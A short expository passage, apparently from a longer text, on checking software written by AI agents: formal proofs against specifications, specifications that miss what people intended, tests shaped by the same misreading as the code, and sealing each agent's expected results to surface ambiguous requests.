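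A machine-checked proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and agents write a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted checker then verifies every step of the proof. This check is just as reliable even if the agents copied one another while writing the proof.

Neither method shows whether the specification describes what people wanted. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet that requirement but would be useless, because the specification doesn't say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Tests have the same weakness if the agents who wrote the program also choose the expected results, because they can build the same misreading of the request into both.

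Sometimes a request can't be met in full. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, no program could meet both the safety target and the cost limit. A test would show which one a program missed, but someone would still have to decide which one to relax.

Sealing can also help at this stage if each agent writes the expected results for the same inputs before reading any other agent's. If the results differ, the request may be ambiguous, and the person who made it can clarify it before any agent writes code. If every agent misreads the request in the same way, their expected results will match and the tests will pass, so that person also needs to read the specification.
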